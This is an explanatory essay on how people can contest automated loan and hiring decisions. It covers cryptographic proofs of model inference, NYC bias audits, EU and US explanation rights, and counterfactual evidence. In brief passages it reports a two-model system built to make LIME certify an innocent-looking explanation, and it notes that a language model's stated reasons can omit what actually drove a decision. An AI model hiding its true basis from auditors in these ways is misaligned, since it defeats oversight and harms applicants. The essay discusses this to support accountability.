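Cryptography lets outsiders check some of a lender's claims while its model stays secret. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's parameters. The code reveals nothing about the parameters, but the lender can't later pass off a different set as the one it committed to. The lender can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show Mara that a stated calculation with the committed parameters gave a stated result, without revealing the parameters.

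*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies this to LIME explanations. The lender commits to its model's parameters before any applications arrive. Each applicant then receives a decision, an explanation and a proof that the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model. The lender can't pick altered copies of an application that produce a convenient explanation, because the random numbers used to generate the copies combine one value from the lender with one from the applicant.

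The test models were small, and the neural networks had two 16-unit layers. A proof for a standard LIME explanation took up to about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. Checking a proof is therefore trivial for the applicant, but the lender's work in generating one grows with the size of the model.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to generate a proof for a run of a 7-billion-parameter language model. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but it relies on an assumption about neural networks instead of a cryptographic guarantee.

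*Sable* (2026) keeps the cryptographic guarantee and takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token to prove the output of a 32-billion-parameter model. This is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because the hardware is faster. At that rate, a proof for a 2,000-token loan file would take roughly 30 to 50 seconds. Sable also proves the exact rounding at every step, which matters when a score is close to the cut-off. It doesn't yet guarantee that the parameters stay secret, but FlashProve does, and takes a similar time per parameter in use.

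These speeds require a powerful GPU. On an ordinary processor, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57 tokens per minute for a model with only 0.27 billion parameters, so the same file would take 35 minutes. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) needed 104 seconds for 16 tokens with the smallest version of GPT-2. Explanations take much longer than decisions because LIME needs the model's output for every altered copy. With the 300 copies that Yadav and colleagues used, one explanation of the loan file would take about two and a half to four hours, even at Sable's rate. A lender could spend that long on a disputed refusal but not on every application.

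A valid proof would stop the dishonest lender from inventing a different model for each applicant, as long as everyone checks their proof against the same commitment. It would not show that the model is fair. The lender could commit to a formula that includes the deduction for age, and the proof of Ines's refusal would still be valid. The lender could also commit to the two-model system that Slack and colleagues built, and ExpProof would certify the innocent-looking explanation because the lender ran LIME correctly.

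Neither a proof nor a replay shows that the input is true. The cut-off and any later rules also need separate evidence unless the proof includes them.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect a model trained to give misleading explanations, and suggest proofs of training as a remedy. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such a proof for XGBoost, showing that a committed model was trained on a committed dataset by the stated method. This would rule out a hand-built switch between two models, but someone would still have to check whether the dataset was accurate and suitable.

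### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City requires a simpler kind of outside check. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers may use certain automated hiring and promotion tools only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. They must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the impact ratio with 100 men and 100 women. If a tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The New York law sets no minimum, so a tool with a ratio of 0.3 would comply if the employer published the figure.

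Few employers seem to have published audits of their hiring tools. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits by early November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. An earlier search, reported in *Null Compliance* (2024), found only 13 audit reports. Neither search proves that employers broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so a rejected candidate may be unable to find the audit that applied at the time.

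Missing data can hide a low ratio. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 60 applicants did not state their sex. If all 60 were women and the tool selected 15 of them, the women's true rate would be 60/160 and the ratio 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data in this way and found that the ratios for many audited tools could fall below 0.8.

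Enforcement has also been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the responsible city agency's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A compliance vendor's guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), says that state auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

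The agency has a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and has made algorithmic decisions a priority. The law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026).

### Why a passed group audit doesn't clear an individual decision

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still compare selection rates between groups. Suppose half of 100 male and half of 100 female applicants are qualified, and a tool picks 50 from each group by lottery. The impact ratio is 1 because both groups are selected at the same rate, but the tool rejects about 25 qualified women and 25 qualified men at random.

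A tool can also have a perfect ratio while consistently rejecting one group. Suppose 20 of the 100 women are over 55, and the tool rejects all of them and advances 50 of the other 80. Women's selection rate is still 0.5, the same as men's. The audit would not reveal the problem, because the law requires figures for sex and race but not for age or disability.

For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the law requires a calculation of the share of each group that scores above the median. Half of the men and half of the women might score above it, but if the employer interviews only the top ten candidates, all ten could be men. The published ratio may also depend on technical choices, since changing the number format made one of the models described earlier pass a fairness test it had failed.

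A poor ratio is equally inconclusive about one person, because a fair tool might have rejected the same candidate. A 58-year-old woman who was turned down therefore can't learn from the published audit whether she was denied an interview because of her age. An auditor with black-box access could test this directly by resubmitting her application with later graduation dates and nothing else changed.

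## Deciding whether the evidence upholds or overturns the decision

After replays, refits and audits have produced their evidence, someone has to decide whether the lender's decision to refuse Mara should stand. The law determines what she can demand from the lender. The lender's answer may give her grounds for reversing the refusal, depending on what kind of error it reveals.

### What European law requires

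The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as too weak. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by not providing "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court enforcing that ruling then asked the EU's highest court what information the company had to provide.

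According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its February 2025 judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.

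Mara's lender could probably comply with a short letter that lists her three inputs, shows how they produced her score of 24, and adds that she would have scored 32 without the missed payment. If the lender used a neural network, sending her the network's parameters would not comply. The words "actually applied" seem to exclude an explanation taken from a different model that happens to give the same answer. A language model's stated reasons would be risky to use instead, since they can omit what changed the decision.

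A company that withholds an explanation as a trade secret must still give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in every case involving a trade secret. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

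Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. As Rijo explains, a company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Under regulators' guidelines, a token review by a human doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. The article covers Mara's case because the software refused her and no one looked at her file.

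The duties can also apply to a company that only supplies a score. In a December 2023 ruling about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU court held that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bureau therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by saying that the lender made the decision.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically blocking drivers' accounts. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, says Uber suspended drivers over suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them over low customer ratings. These decisions were automated because no human took part, and significant because blocked drivers lost income. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*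 adds that the case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, and that Uber had told drivers too little about the process. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

The fine concerns how Uber made these decisions, not whether each one was right. A driver who wants to clear their name still needs evidence that they did not commit fraud.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It also applies when a person bases the decision on the system's output, so a lender couldn't avoid it by having an officer sign each refusal. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment that delayed the Act's logging duties until December 2027 also delayed the rules that define high-risk uses, so people probably won't be able to use the right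 before then. The UK has loosened its rules, and since February 2026 has allowed most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, according to Rijo.

### What US lenders have to tell applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B give a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so a letter telling Mara only that she scored 24 against a cut-off of 30 would break the rule. Lenders must meet these requirements even when their models are hard to explain.

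The regulation's official commentary requires the lender to give reasons it actually used. But it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender could therefore lawfully give "missed payments" as a reason without telling Mara about the eight-point penalty or the change that would have been enough.

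The Fair Credit Reporting Act may help Mara more. It requires a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report to name the bureau that supplied it. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute any errors. Mara could discover from her copy that the missed payment belongs to someone else, though getting the bureau to correct its file doesn't by itself oblige the lender to reconsider. California also has rules on automated decision-making, which companies must follow from January 2027.

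### Why an absurd explanation doesn't prove a wrong decision

Once Mara has an explanation, she might look for something absurd in it and argue that the refusal must be a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this strategy. They trained a deliberately overcomplicated decision tree on the German credit data, and it refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. A larger loan should not be easier to get, so the model had evidently learned something false. (It was right 68% of the time, in a dataset where 70% of borrowers were good risks.)

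Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a conflict like this shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant. They examine three kinds of explanation, each paired with an intuition that it might violate:

- A counterfactual can violate the intuition that nearly identical people should get the same decision.
- LIME can violate the intuition that an input should push the score in a certain direction.
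- Anchors, a method that finds a rule under which nearby cases almost always get the same decision, can violate the intuition that certain facts are enough to settle a case.

Their counterexamples use a single input, x, between 0 and 1. In lending terms, x is the applicant's true chance of repaying, and the lender should approve anyone whose chance is at least 0.5. The lender's model is badly wrong. It estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

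| True chance, x | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 could complain that someone almost identical, at 0.26, would get the loan, but the mistake is the approval at 0.26. At 0.60, LIME would show that a higher chance of repaying lowers the estimate, which is backwards, yet the model is right to approve this applicant and everyone within 0.1 of them. At 0.55, Anchors could return the rule that the model approves everyone between 0.26 and 0.74. This conflicts with the sound rule that the lender should refuse people below 0.5, but the decision at 0.55 is still correct.

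All of this assumes that the intuition is right, but intuitions about lending can be wrong. Very high incomes, for example, may go with unstable self-employment. Nothing in Mara's formula is absurd, because more income always helps and more debt always hurts. It treats a score of 29.9 very differently from a score of 30, but every cut-off separates some scores that are nearly equal.

The proofs show that a conflict is not enough to overturn a decision. But if two applicants should get the same decision and don't, one of the decisions is wrong, and the refused applicant has a fair reason to ask the lender to check which.

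### Evidence that undermines the refusal itself

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision itself: incorrect input values, relevant facts that the model did not use, and conflicting predictions from equally good models.

Mara's best ground for overturning the refusal is the incorrect missed payment. If she proves that it belongs to another customer, the lender's own model gives her a score of 32 and approves her. The lender could then defend the refusal only by doubting the model it relies on. But a correction has to change the outcome. If the only mistake were an income recorded as 32 instead of 34, she would score 25 after the correction and the refusal would stand. The lender also has to test the correction on the version of the model that refused her. If it tested the missed payment correction on its newer model C, she would score 27.6, and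 the lender might wrongly conclude that the error had made no difference.

Now suppose the missed payment is really hers, but the phone company admits that it sent the bill to her old address. The formula has no input for that. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this case to that of a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts and a version history. They argue that the decision-maker should consider such evidence, citing the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. A loan officer who accepted the phone company's letter might disregard the eight-point penalty and approve her loan.

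To support the principle, they offer a proof that, with ideal models, more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The result holds for a cut-off of 50% but can fail for others. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment and has 100 applicants with an 85% chance each. It approves them all, and 15 default. New evidence then shows that 50 of them are certain to repay and the other 50 have a 70% chance. The lender now refuses the second group, 35 of whom would have repaid, so its wrong decisions rise from 15 to 35.

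The lender is still better off by its own standard. An 80% cut-off makes sense if one default costs as much as turning away four good borrowers, and at that ratio the cost of the lender's errors falls from 60 units to 35. The principle therefore still holds, but it is a reason to consider all the evidence, and Mara will submit only what helps her. The officer should ask what else there is to know about the missed payment before waiving the penalty.

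Conflicting models are a weaker ground for overturning a decision. In the earlier example, 64 of 100 refits refused Mara and 36 approved her. Only one of those decisions can be correct on her data, so at least 36% of the models are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues treat that percentage as a lower bound on the chance that the decision is incorrect.

That bound applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone knows what it will decide. The lender's model refused Mara, so it is wrong only if the correct decision was to approve her, and the theorem gives no probability for that. The split shows that the lender's training process is unreliable in her case, which is a good reason to have a person review her file but not to reverse the refusal outright. Her argument would be much stronger if 95 of the 100 refits had approved her, because the lender's model would then be an outlier.

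The lender also needs enough refits, because a small set tends to understate the conflict among them. If 36% of all possible refits would approve Mara, the less common decision in a set of three would make up only 23% of the set on average.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express a point of view fits well with submitting new facts, and the Court's remark about different data supports letting people test altered inputs. Their argument that lenders must also disclose conflicts between models is more ambitious, and the press release on Dun & Bradstreet does not mention such conflicts.

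### What counterfactuals can contribute to an appeal

Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they set a lower standard of proof. They distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, and they require only the first for contesting a decision. An absurd counterfactual might meet that standard even though it proves only that there is an error nearby.

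They also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. Ines, the 64-year-old whose lender secretly deducts ten points from anyone over 60, scored 24. If she were 35 and nothing else changed, she would score 34 and get the loan. If the lender is not allowed to penalize her age, this one counterfactual is direct evidence that it did, and she wouldn't have to show that she would repay.

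Ines can rely on this even if a smaller change, such as slightly lower debts, would also have reversed the refusal. Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to use any counterfactual that exposes a forbidden influence, not only the one a program ranks closest to their case. Such a counterfactual usually doesn't give useful advice, because people can rarely change the traits that lenders must ignore.

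A counterfactual is sometimes only part of the case against a decision. One discrimination lawsuit over personality tests in hiring concerned Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. Huang and Grote point out that the claim holds only if a better test result would have got him an interview. It also requires evidence that his illness caused the poor result and was irrelevant to the work, which his earlier job reports could help to show.

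Testing one trait at a time can miss discrimination. A hiring model might reject a non-white woman's application, and still reject it when only her race is changed to white or only her sex to male, but accept it when both are changed. Three yes-or-no traits give seven combinations of changes to test, and ten give 1,023.

A lender that expects a dispute also has an incentive to choose a counterfactual that hides a mistake. If it told Mara only about her debt ratio, she might spend a year paying down her debts without learning of the missed payment. For errors like this, Huang and Grote recommend showing people the data on file.

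For other errors, they propose that applicants choose a limited number of changes to test, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. The limit protects other people's privacy and the lender's secrets, because a few scores could reveal a formula as simple as the one used for Mara. Returning only "approve" or "refuse" would reveal less, but applicants would also learn less from each test.

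### Asking for a justification instead

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people affected by automated decisions need a justification more than an explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, a man who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease donates blood to get a free test. Wanting the test explains why he donated but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting patients at risk.

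In their view, LIME and SHAP are supposed to give motivating reasons but produce approximations after the fact, which are neither the real cause of a decision nor a moral defence of it. They also argue that understanding a system is not enough for trust. They imagine a simple, transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating donated organs that lowers a patient's chances for driving a red sports car. Nobody should accept this system, even though everyone can see how it works. Conversely, doctors trusted paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, because trials had shown that it was safe and effective.

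To justify Mara's refusal, the lender might show that borrowers with a missed payment default more often, that the cut-off balances the harm of bad loans against the harm of refusing good borrowers, and that the resulting pattern of approvals is fair. Babic and colleagues want people, not software, to do this moral reasoning. They leave open when someone should be entitled to a justification, but suggest that justifications matter most for sensitive decisions about scarce resources such as medical care. For less serious decisions, people might have to apply for one.

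They compare this to an American appeals court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and doesn't investigate what motivated the judge. The comparison doesn't fit Mara's case well, because an appeals court usually accepts the facts the trial court found. A reviewer who accepted the missed payment as fact would uphold a refusal based on somebody else's record.

It works even less well for Ines. Her lender could defend the refusal by citing her debt ratio of 40, which a cautious lender might reasonably consider too high, even though the deduction for age caused the refusal. Babic and colleagues accept that a court would care if a judge had taken a bribe, and a secret deduction for age seems just as relevant. But nobody would discover the deduction without investigating what caused the refusal. A justification therefore has to begin with a true account of what the system used, even if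 that account can't settle whether the result was acceptable.

### Matching each claim to its evidence

An organization that defends a decision may make several claims at once, and evidence for one of them may not support the others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Mara's case |
|---|---|---|
| "We applied our rules correctly" | The decision record and a replay on the same version | The replay gives 24 and a refusal |
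| "Your data were right" | Original sources, checked with the applicant | Fails if the missed payment is not hers |
| "This was the main reason" | Attributions from the model that decided, with a reference case fixed in advance; for a language model, a test that removes the stated reason | Debt or the missed payment, depending on the reference case |
| "This change would have been enough" | A run with the changed input, including any later rules | True of a debt ratio of 30, with her other inputs unchanged |
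| "The same file would get the same result" | Re-runs under the original settings, enough of them to limit the possible flip rate | One is enough for her formula; a language model may need hundreds |
| "Anyone alike would be refused" | Proof that everyone faced the same version, cut-off and staff overrides | True of anyone with her three inputs under this formula |
| "Any reasonable model would refuse you" | Refits chosen without reference to her case | Fails, because 36 of 100 refits approve her |
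| "Your religion played no part" | Repeated tests that change only that detail, and checks for inputs that stand in for it | The formula has no such input, but a model that reads her letter needs testing |
| "A person reviewed it" | A record of what the reviewer saw, and evidence that they could and did overrule the system | Nobody reviewed it |
| "The refusal was correct" | True data, accurate estimates for similar applicants, a defensible cut-off and a fair hearing for new evidence | Wrong by the lender's own rule if the payment is not hers; otherwise, only making the loan could show whether she would repay |

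If the lender didn't keep the model version or the source of the missed payment, neither Mara nor the lender can prove whether there was a mistake. An appeals process needs a rule for such cases. Freiesleben and colleagues question whether an organization should automate decisions at all if it can't give people what they need to contest them. A more modest rule would count the missing evidence against the lender, since only the lender could have kept it, and require the lender to decide her application again using data she has checked.
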